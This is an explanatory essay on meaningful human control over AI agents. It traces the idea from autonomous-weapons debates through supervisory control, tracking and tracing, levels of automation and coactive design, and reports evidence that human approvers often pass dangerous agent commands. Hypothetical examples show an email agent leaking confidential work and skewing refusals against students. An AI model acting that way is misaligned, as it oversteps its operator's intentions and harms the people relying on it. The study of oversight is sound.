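# Meaningful human control over AI agents: shared goals, task allocation and initiative

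## Meaningful human control and what AI agents change

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people direct a machine according to their own reasons and can rightly be held responsible for the result, rather than merely being present while it works. Campaigners and diplomats first used the phrase about weapons. Researchers now also use it about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions themselves, often over many steps and with tools such as an email account or a code editor.

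Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that handles professional correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts incoming messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. Her correspondents include collaborators, students, journalists and administrative staff, who are not all entitled to the same information. The agent handles dozens of items an hour. At thirty an hour, it would handle 240 in an eight-hour day, and checking each for one minute would take her four hours.

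She has some control over that day's correspondence as the operator, the person for whom the agent acts and who directs it. She wrote its instructions, switched it on, can switch it off, and can read the log in the evening. But the agent could still have told a journalist, at eleven in the morning, something that a collaborator had asked her to keep quiet.

### Where the phrase came from

The debate about weapons started from a similar gap between formal and actual control. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without referring to a human authority, would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal.

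*Killer Robots*, an April 2013 policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, compared the two statements. Nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a person setting at least some parameters of its mission. If that were enough, the minister's promise would rule out nothing. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects; a person has to start the attack by a positive action; and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack have to be accountable for what follows. The group added, in what is probably the paper's most important sentence for anyone thinking about agents, that control stops being meaningful once a system is carrying out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

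In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the group Article 36 asked the governments that negotiate on such weapons at what point human control ceases to be meaningful. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". It reported that many states had welcomed the phrase at a meeting in May 2014, while others wanted more work on it. Part of the phrase's appeal was its vagueness. UNIDIR pointed out that the laws of war already rely on undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering".

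The vagueness also hid real disagreements. People who used the phrase often didn't specify whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. They also disagreed about what counted as control. Some thought a person had to monitor the system and make every critical decision, while others thought good design and reliable, predictable functioning could be enough, without a person approving each attack. The dispute about what counts as control has returned almost unchanged with AI agents.

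In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper first circulated to diplomats in April 2016, Roff and Moyes (2021) traced the requirement to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, with no real awareness of the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. They acknowledged that the word "meaningful" served mainly to signal that the concept still needed collective definition.

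To give the idea content, they listed things that strengthen human control over technology in general. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. Someone should act in time and be able to intervene in time, and there should be accountability to a certain standard. Nothing on the list is specific to weapons, which helps to explain why the idea spread so easily to other fields. Researchers have since applied it to automated cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation, and philosophers have condensed it into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

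### In, on and out of the loop

An older vocabulary classifies human involvement by where a person sits in relation to the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) has the standard definitions for weapons. With a human *in* the loop, the robot selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it selects and fires while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it does both without human input. The research-group leader would be in the loop if she approved every reply before it went out, on the loop if she monitored the replies and could stop them, and out of the loop if she did neither.

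These terms describe a person's position but not much of what the person can do in it. The C-RAM, an American gun system, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to an army publication, a human operator certifies the target. But the military analyst P. W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, put the time for overriding the machine at half a second and found few operators willing to challenge what they took to be its better judgement. Psychologists call this tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong automation bias. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision by a person on the loop is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. A person's position can also change while the machine stays the same. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot waited for a human command before firing, but an engineering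 journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

Requiring a person to approve each action in advance may not make an agent much safer, because people often approve dangerous actions. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in its manual mode asks for permission before it runs commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

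The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result as an argument for replacing manual approval with an automated check. The exact rate may therefore not apply to people protecting their own projects. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the artificial conditions, since they stayed the same throughout. In the usage data, by contrast, users rejected 39% of plans when Claude presented a whole plan for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people still seem to judge a course of action and largely stop judging its individual steps.

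### Supervisory control

Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago in power plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others studied it as supervisory control, in which a person directs and oversees a machine that carries out the task. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

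Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave a strict definition of supervisory control. One or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The computer "closes a control loop" by sensing, acting and sensing the effects of its action without waiting for the person. Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which carry over to the secretary agent as follows.

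| Function | What the supervisor does | With the secretary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the machine should do, including subgoals | Decides which correspondence to delegate |
| Teach | Programs or instructs the machine accordingly | Writes the agent's instructions and grants it access |
| Monitor | Watches the automatic operation and makes small adjustments | Watches replies go out |
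| Intervene | Breaks into the automatic operation to stop, redirect or take over | Halts the agent or answers a message herself |
| Learn | Uses the experience to plan better | Reads the log and revises the instructions |

Sheridan and Hennessy wrote "instruct" where later versions have "teach". Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, used "teach" and listed six functions, including a separate one for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. These small differences matter less than the different speeds at which the functions run. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop. An intervention leads back to new instructions after some delay, and learning feeds into planning only at long intervals.

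Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a person cannot be aware of every event in a complex, semiautonomous system at once, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full information. They also wrote that an operator who doubts the machine spends a good deal of time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point would prefer to do the job unaided and would be more efficient that way. The research-group leader who spends four hours checking is close to that point.

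Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, think that supervisory control, a scheme built for control rooms, fits present-day AI poorly. In their account, it relies on a fixed allocation of tasks, which breaks down when circumstances change. It also leaves operators with so little to do that they lose track of the situation and cannot step in competently when the automation fails. The paper cites the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of the Rio–Paris flight. Systems that take instructions in ordinary language also blur the order of the functions, because the person goes on instructing while the work is under way. Tsamados and colleagues prefer to treat control as something that people and machines produce together. These are good reasons not to treat the five functions as a procedure to follow, but the functions remain useful as a list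 of the places where a person can exert influence. Baum and colleagues use them to locate where agents cause trouble.

### What agents change

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a shift, within a couple of years, from chatbots that answered questions to agents that write and execute code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. Anthropic says Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. An earlier company study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, found that top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. By August 2026, Anthropic was saying that its models could practically be left running for hours on large tasks, and the robotics company Nuro was running research agents overnight and reviewing their finished work in the morning.

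Work of this kind consists of many small actions. A weapon's operator can authorise an attack, and a doctor using a diagnostic system can accept or reject a diagnosis, but the secretary's work often has no comparable point at which a person decides. Suppose the agent tells one journalist that the group has a paper coming, mentions a collaborator's name to another, and puts the word "submission" in the title of a meeting that a third person can see. A sensible person wouldn't object to any one of these actions, but together they may give away unpublished work that the group had promised to keep confidential.

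Baum and colleagues argue that neither of the usual remedies helps here. If the operator reviews every action, she is again making each decision herself, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If she reviews totals and patterns instead, the agent keeps its autonomy, but the review is too coarse to catch what she cares about, and she may see a harmful pattern only after the harm is done. In Sheridan's terms, monitoring is weak, which also weakens intervention, because a person can only interrupt what she has noticed. Supervision then depends more on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards.

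That shift requires the operator to state explicitly much of what she would leave unsaid with a person, a burden that the analogy with staff tends to hide. A human assistant picks up the purposes behind instructions from training, colleagues and conversation, and the supervisor can ask whether the assistant sees why something matters. An AI agent can also answer that question fluently, but Baum and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee that talking it over will change the dispositions that govern what the agent does next.

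The argument is strongest for long runs of low-stakes actions, and it should not be extended to everything an agent does, because some decisions have higher stakes. *Open Challenges in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant organising a user's busy week, which may acceptably move a routine appointment on its own but perhaps not cancel an important meeting. Too many requests for confirmation make the assistant useless, and too much independence violates the user's expectations. To ask only about the important meetings, it must be able to tell which ones they are. In the study that Digital Watch summarises, experienced users stopped approving each step but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. That works only if someone is watching the screen, which is not the case at Nuro overnight.

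The difficulty breaks down into three questions. The first is which messages the agent answers, which it only drafts replies to, which it leaves alone, and who decides this. The second is whose goals come first when goals conflict. The research-group leader wants an empty inbox tonight, but she also wants collaborators to still trust her group in five years, and an agent that clears the inbox with curt refusals can damage that trust. The third is who takes the initiative. When the agent notices that a deadline is about to slip, it can write to the collaborator unprompted, ask the leader first, or wait for her instruction.

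## How to tell whether an agent is under meaningful human control

The answers to these three questions affect how much control the research-group leader has, so comparing them requires a test of control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed an influential one, taken from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. They argued that people control their actions well enough to be morally responsible for them only when the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a stranger in trouble outside and knows he ought to help, but cannot go out, fails the first condition. Someone acting after brainwashing may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are somebody else's.

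Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply the same two requirements to people and machine together. They call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary. Neither requires a person to approve each action or be nearby when it happens. This puts them closer to those in the old dispute about weapons who thought good design could be enough, although they doubted that the weapons of the time could meet the conditions.

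### Tracking

A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change the system's behavior. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. They adapted the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, a television viewer sees Roger Federer win a Wimbledon final, unaware that rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's match. Federer later wins this year's final. The viewer's belief that he won this year is true, but she would have held it even if he had lost, so she doesn't know that he won.

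For a machine, the idea comes down to two conditional statements. Let R be a reason and A the behaviour it calls for:

- If R held, the system would do A.
- If R did not hold, the system would not do A.

In the secretary agent's case, R might be a collaborator's request to keep a result quiet, and A might be leaving that result out of replies to journalists. An agent that leaves it out may be tracking the request, or it may never tell journalists anything. To find out which, a tester would keep the journalist's message the same and change only the request, for example by adding an email in which the collaborator lifts it. If the agent still leaves the result out, it was responding to the word "journalist" rather than to the request.

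Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same fault in an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies. It classified the pictures correctly by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

An agent can fail to track in two ways. It can get the facts wrong, for instance by not noticing that a paper is still unpublished, or get them right but not respond to what they mean for the leader. Testers can run a software agent through hundreds of altered inboxes, which nobody could do with a weapon in battle. But passing these tests is only partial evidence that the agent will handle variations the testers didn't think of.

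Tracking also doesn't make a system morally acceptable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon serves the commander's reasons, and the commander is plainly to blame. They conclude that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

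### Tracing

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver cannot drive properly when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink. Similarly, the research-group leader can be responsible for an email her agent sends while she is asleep, provided she understood what she was setting up the evening before.

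Tracing can fail without anyone meaning harm. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its commanders will deal with them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, so nobody both understands it and feels responsible for it.

Something similar could easily happen with the secretary agent. Suppose the company that sells it knows that the agent sometimes carries details from one email conversation into another, and the terms of use make the customer responsible for everything. The leader accepts those terms but believes the agent keeps her correspondents apart. The agent may track her reasons on most days and still fail on tracing. A warning in the terms would help only if she read and understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore call for training, and for a duty on designers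 to enable users to check a system before relying on it.

### Reasons close to the action and far from it

Any action has many reasons behind it, and a system can respond to some and miss others. Baum and colleagues use Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to a single action, such as the intention to brake now or send this draft. Distal reasons are broader and more remote in time, such as plans, values, the duties of a role and the norms of an institution. A car may turn right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, because she is going home, and because she wants an early night before work.

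The main example is the dual-mode car, which can be driven by a person or drive itself under that person's supervision. In 2016 a driver died when his car, in its automated mode, failed to recognise a large white truck crossing its path. If only proximal reasons mattered, the car was under his control, because it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake and turned if he had turned the wheel. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car couldn't carry out that plan when neither he nor its sensors had picked out the truck. A better-designed car would have detected that he was no longer responding to warnings, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. That car would have been more automated and, on this account, under more meaningful human control.

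Reasons can conflict, so a designer needs a way to rank them. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule of following the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Under this rule, a woman driving by hand in fog would keep steering until she was about to hit a wreck she couldn't see. The car would then swerve, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to keep going straight. A less comfortable consequence is that the car could also force an unwilling driver to stop and help at an accident, because laws are more distal than any driver's plans.

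With an AI agent, the distal failure may be harder to see than a crash. Baum and colleagues imagine the secretary agent declining meetings over a week because the slot is taken, the topic is marginal, or the person is unfamiliar. Each refusal has a sound reason, but most go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the leader regards supervising students as one of her central duties. Testing the refusals one at a time would miss the problem, so a tester would have to compare whole weeks and ask whether the pattern would differ if she had no students to supervise.

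Reasons can also change during the work. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026), a paper about making art and other works with generative AI, argues that the original tracking condition fits such work badly because creators often discover, revise or abandon their reasons as they go. Cao would require that a person's reasons can form and change over time, that she reflects on them, that they affect how the work develops, and that she can reject the system's default direction. The argument is about authorship, but it also applies to correspondence. The leader may realise that she dislikes the tone of a refusal to a student only when she reads the draft. An agent that had learned her preferences last month and stuck to them would still pass a test based on last month's reasons, even though she now dislikes the tone.

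### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said that a system has to track human reasons, but did not specify whose. Those reasons could be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules even if its driver interprets them in their own way.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues take up, pointed out that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person takes herself to be acting on. A normative reason is one that actually counts for or against an action, whether or not she acts on it. If the leader believes that a paper has come out when the journal has delayed it, her motivating reasons favour telling the journalist about it, but her normative reasons do not.

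Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires a system to track normative reasons, drawing on the theories of responsibility from which the tracking condition comes. A person with an irresistible addiction easily acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. But she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If control over one's own conduct means being able to respond to good reasons, a machine that only mirrors its operator's wishes is not under that kind of control.

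This makes it hard to assign responsibility. Under some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, everyone has a reason to bring about anything that would make the world better. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. If keeping the collaborator's secret prevents harm, the leader, the collaborator and the company that made the agent all have the same reason to keep it. The agent may track that reason perfectly, but because everyone shares it, the tracking cannot show who should answer for what the agent does.

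Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons an operator gives her agent depend on her roles. The leader must protect unpublished work because her institution has a confidentiality rule, and she must make time for students because she supervises them. The confidentiality rule may rest on reasons that anyone would share, but it applies to this agent's work through her position. In that sense the agent is tracking *her* reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this reply works only when somebody has such a role.

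That covers a good deal of office work. It seems weaker when someone has an agent plan a holiday, because few duties there come with a position. Veluwenkamp prefers a simpler solution, which is to use only tracing, and not tracking, to find the responsible person. This loses little, because the tracing condition already requires an identifiable person who understands the system and her responsibility for it. The two alternatives he considers have greater drawbacks. Denying that agent-neutral reasons exist would rule out many moral theories, and returning to motivating reasons would separate the test from the theories of responsibility that support it.

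### Four properties a designer can check

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four more concrete properties in *Meaningful human control*. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, brainstormed the list from the two conditions, so it is a considered proposal and not an experimental result. They illustrate the properties with a car that drives itself under supervision and a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice.

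The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stay within it. Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated car can function, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version adds the conditions in which a system ought to function. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for instance, but it ought not to be. A designer would check whether these limits are written down, whether they reflect the concerns of the people affected, and whether anything keeps the agent within them. The secretary agent can answer a student who writes in distress about a failed exam, but perhaps it shouldn't. The designer could send such a message and see whether it reaches the leader. Baum and colleagues would have the operator write such limits into an agenda before the agent starts.

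People and AI should also have compatible understandings of the task, each other's abilities and who is in charge. In a car, for example, it is dangerous for the driver to believe that the car is steering when it has handed control back. A designer of the secretary agent could ask the leader what she means by "deal with this", including whether it gives the agent permission to refuse, and compare her answer with what the agent does. In hiring, the employer and the applicants may have different ideas of competence, and the software may use yet another definition.

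The third property is that a person should not be held responsible for more than she has the authority to do, or be given authority to do more than she is able to do. A designer would check whether each person, with the time and information she has, could do what others would later blame her for not doing. The employer in the hiring example fails this check because it has the authority to set the pass mark but receives no explanation of the scores and can hardly judge whether they are any good.

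The driver who supervises the automated car has a similar problem. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, point out that rules can formally give such a driver more control than a bored and distracted person can exercise. In their view, a driver who had no fair chance to meet an obligation deserves less blame for the accident. By the same reasoning, if the research-group leader's university told her to supervise every message, she would deserve less blame for one she had no time to check.

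Finally, the agent's actions should be linked to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. Someone should be able to trace an outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. For example, a designer could pick a sent email at random and try to find out whether it was allowed by the leader's instruction, a company default, or a permission granted months ago. A good log may be enough for that. But people should also know at the time that they are making a morally important decision, and no log can guarantee this. When the leader gave the agent access to her calendar, she may not have realised that other people would see the titles of the meetings it created.

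### Applying the test to personal agents

*Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) restates the four properties for agents that manage a person's affairs. The user should know which duties the agent is meant to fulfil. She should be able to follow what it does and ask about it. She or somebody else should be able to observe its decisions and intervene. She should also learn where its actions are leading and with what consequences. These demands are reasonable, but Kuilman and colleagues found that applying them first requires some difficult choices.

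One choice is how broad to make the agent's duties. A personal agent may write letters, buy tickets and negotiate contracts, and the stakes of these tasks differ greatly. Kuilman and colleagues imagine an agent that negotiates a job for its user and greedily accepts one that pays well but offers no chance of advancement. If many such agents bargain greedily, some users may bear most of the harm. A designer could tell the agent to consider other people's welfare too, but then its user might deny responsibility for a bad result by saying the agent acted for the greater good.

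Another choice is whether the agent should follow what the user wants now or what she would want with more time and knowledge. An agent that follows her better-informed preferences may serve her better, but she will find it harder to understand. She may then accept a mistake because she assumes the agent knows best. Veluwenkamp's argument has the same practical problem, because an agent that responds to good reasons its operator hasn't recognised may do better on tracking but be harder for her to understand and interrupt.

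A designer must also decide how much weight the agent gives to the preferences of people other than its user. An agent that considers those preferences might leave flights out of a user's travel options because most of those people object to flying, even though the user is in a hurry. Kuilman and colleagues note that someone other than its user may have meaningful control over such an agent.

Users also differ in how well they understand an agent and how capable they are of intervening, so the same product can be under one person's meaningful control but not another's. This is a serious problem for any scheme that would test an agent once, before release, and approve it for everyone.

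Kuilman and colleagues conclude that there are no standards against which to measure these assistants. Part of the difficulty was that companies had described their plans only vaguely. Once an agent exists with a known set of tools and accounts, a designer can at least say what it is able to do. But someone still has to decide whether it should follow present or better-informed wishes, and whether other people's interests should count, because more information won't settle those questions.

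### Is the test too vague?

Critics say "meaningful human control" has too many meanings, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that it is ill-defined. "Meaningful" might describe the control, the people qualified to exercise it, or the things in life that people want to decide for themselves. The human might be a designer, an operator, a government or a person affected by the system. The control might be over the data used to train a system, over what it produces, or over whether anyone should use AI for the task at all. Some of these aims are incompatible. If the agent filters students' messages according to the leader's priorities without telling them, she gains control over her time, but a student loses some control over how to reach her because he can't tell whether a person has read his message.

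The best reply is that different people can control different parts of a system, and that a claim about control should say who controls what, and for which reasons. "The agent is under meaningful human control" is too vague to check, but a tester can try to refute a specific claim such as "The leader controls who hears about unpublished work, and the agent responds to her duties of confidentiality." Precision doesn't settle whose control should take priority when two people's interests conflict, but that is a moral disagreement that no definition would remove. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. People who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the norms the system should follow.

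The lack of thresholds is a more serious problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of "sufficient" responsiveness and a "reasonable threshold" but give no figures for how often an agent must respond correctly or how well its operator must understand it. They argue that the standard depends on the setting, so a robot in health care should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties and argue that more of a property means more control, while a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control.

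That is enough for a designer choosing between two versions of an agent, but not for a regulator or an employer who has to say yes or no. The designer can tell that the version that warns the leader about who will be able to see her meeting titles is better than the one that doesn't.

The problem is worst for tracing, which is met when a person "understands or is in the position to understand" the system. If having access to the manual counts, nearly every operator passes, and the condition rules out almost as little as the British minister's promise about weapons did. A stricter version could count the mistakes the leader makes when predicting what her agent would do with twenty real messages. Researchers measure control in experiments, but the number of mistakes to allow would still depend on their consequences, which might be an awkwardly timed meeting or a broken promise to a collaborator.

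## Ways of dividing tasks between operator and machine

The tasks the research-group leader gives her agent partly determine whether she can predict what it will do. Designers were dividing work between people and machines long before AI agents existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared the abilities of people and machines in a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council. The comparison became known as Fitts's list, or MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". It suggests breaking a job into tasks and giving each one to whichever side does it better.

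For the secretary agent, this gives a sensible first answer. The agent can sort a hundred messages without tiring, while the leader knows which collaborator is still annoyed about last year's author list. But the answer changes with every new model. If the agent comes to write better refusals than she does, this method would assign it all of them, even though she may want to know which students she is turning away. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, side with critics who answered Fitts with an "Un-Fitts list", which emphasises how people and machines can improve each other's work and make up for each other's limits. A plain division of tasks leaves this out.

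### The ten levels of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank were studying remotely operated underwater vehicles. They did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous one, so they described ten levels of automation, from manual work to full automation. Tsamados and colleagues reproduce the scale, which follows in slightly shortened form.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
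| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did |
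| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person |

Claude Code in its manual mode is at level 5, because it proposes a command and runs it once the user approves. In auto mode, where an automated check replaces most of those approvals, it is at about level 7. If a user approves a whole plan and then lets the agent carry it out, the agent is at level 5 for the plan and level 7 for the commands.

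More recent scales for AI agents usually have five levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each level after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, in the narrow sense of someone who plans the work herself and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the work and can take over the agent's part. A *consultant* (level 3) gives feedback while the agent leads. An *approver* (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her approval for something consequential. An *observer* (level 5) can only watch the agent or switch it off. The paper places OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which is also called Operator, at level 2. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code, set level 2 as its minimum for inclusion.

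Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose the level separately from the agent's abilities. They imagine the same model, with the same tools, researching the economic impact of generative AI at each level. The level 3 agent might ask the user what she wants from the report before writing it. The level 4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm. The user has a say in both cases, but at level 4 she reacts to a choice the agent has already made, and people approve such choices very readily, as the experiment with dangerous commands showed.

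Feng and colleagues propose a test for finding an agent's level of autonomy. An evaluator runs the agent without any help and, if it falls short of a set success rate, adds user approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reaches that rate. The test doesn't separate ability from design well, because an agent that can't do the task alone gets the same level as one whose developer made it wait for the user.

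### Why critics reject a single scale

Scales like these remain popular. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels to sort a company's own agents by risk, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its five levels to Sheridan and Verplank's ten. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

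Part of the problem is that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", but later designers applied it to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. In a 2007 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, cars had to navigate a course on their own. A car that could follow a road but couldn't handle traffic was semi-autonomous in the race but fully autonomous at following an empty road.

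The order of the levels is also doubtful. At level 2, the computer only offers options. Suppose the secretary agent offers the leader three meeting times and leaves out the one the student asked for. If she can't see the original request, the agent has made much of the decision. She might have more control over an agent at level 7 that books the meeting and shows her everything.

A single number for autonomy also combines two meanings of the word. Johnson and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to do it without outside control. The secretary agent might be able to run the whole inbox but have permission only to write drafts.

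In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens partly remedied this by dividing automation into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and giving each its own level. The secretary agent could then have a high level of automation for reading and sorting but a low level for sending. This is a clear improvement for anyone writing an agent's permissions. Johnson and colleagues object that it still ignores how the functions depend on one another. They cite the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a human activity without otherwise changing the work.

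Suppose the leader hands over the task of declining meetings. She saves time but stops seeing who asks for them. She may have noticed from those requests that a student was stuck, which affected whom she supervised more closely. Nobody would have listed "notice who is stuck" as a task, so nobody would have thought to assign it.

A level is still a useful label for one kind of action, such as "replies to journalists need approval". It gives much less information about a whole agent, and very little about how much control the operator has.

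### Automation and control as two dimensions

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a device can be high or low on each. He rejects the trade-off implied by a single scale, on which every increase in automation appears to reduce the person's control.

An airbag has a high level of automation and little human control, because nobody could react in time to operate it. A piano has little automation and a high level of human control, which people want because they enjoy mastering the instrument. A mousetrap has little of either. For most complex work, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both, as with surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

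A design can have too much automation or too much human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that one of its automatic systems could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. But some limits on human control are clearly good. For example, pilots cannot engage reverse thrust on a jet engine until a sensor in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground.

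The car that stops itself when its driver no longer responds supports Shneiderman's argument, because it is both more automated and under more meaningful control. But the surgeon has high control partly because she attends to every movement, and the research-group leader can't attend to 240 messages a day. The two dimensions show that the leader doesn't have to give up control in proportion to what she delegates, but they don't show how she or the agent's designer can keep it.

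### An interdependence analysis, step by step

The method in *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) begins with what the operator and machine need from each other, or their interdependence. Some of these needs are hard, meaning that the work cannot go ahead without help. Others are soft, meaning that help, such as a warning to watch your step, would make the work faster or more reliable.

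They used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through disaster-response tasks. The operators saw the robot's surroundings only through its sensors, and DARPA imposed a delay of at least half a second on the connection. One subtask was picking up a hose.

The designer first breaks the subtask into parts and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities that each part requires, then lists the possible arrangements. Here there were two: the robot performs and the operator supports, or the other way round.

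Next, the designer colours a table. For whoever performs a part, green means able to do it, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means partly able, and red means unable. For whoever supports, the colours describe what help could achieve. Red means that no help is possible, orange that the performer cannot manage without it, yellow that it would improve reliability, and green that it would improve efficiency. In words, some of the results were these:

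| Part of the task | Robot | Operator | What the team decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the feet | Has to do it | Can hardly help, because of the delay | Work hard on reliable walking |
| Recognising the hose | Unable | Finds it easy | Leave it to the operator |
| Positioning the hand | Able, but not reliably | Able, but not reliably | Let either do it, with help from the other |
| Checking the grasp | Unable | Able, with a good view | Give the operator a better view |

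The designer then works out what each arrangement requires for *observability* (each party can see what it needs to know about the other and the task), *predictability* (each can rely on what the other will do) and *directability* (each can influence the other's behaviour). For recognising the hose, the operator had to see it and be able to tell the robot where it was. The team met both requirements with a virtual hose, which the operator dragged into place on the video or a three-dimensional model. If the virtual hose later drifted away from the real one, the operator could see that the robot had lost track of its position and drag the virtual hose back. Similarly, a virtual arm turned red if the robot couldn't reach the chosen position, so the operator knew this before commanding the real arm to move.

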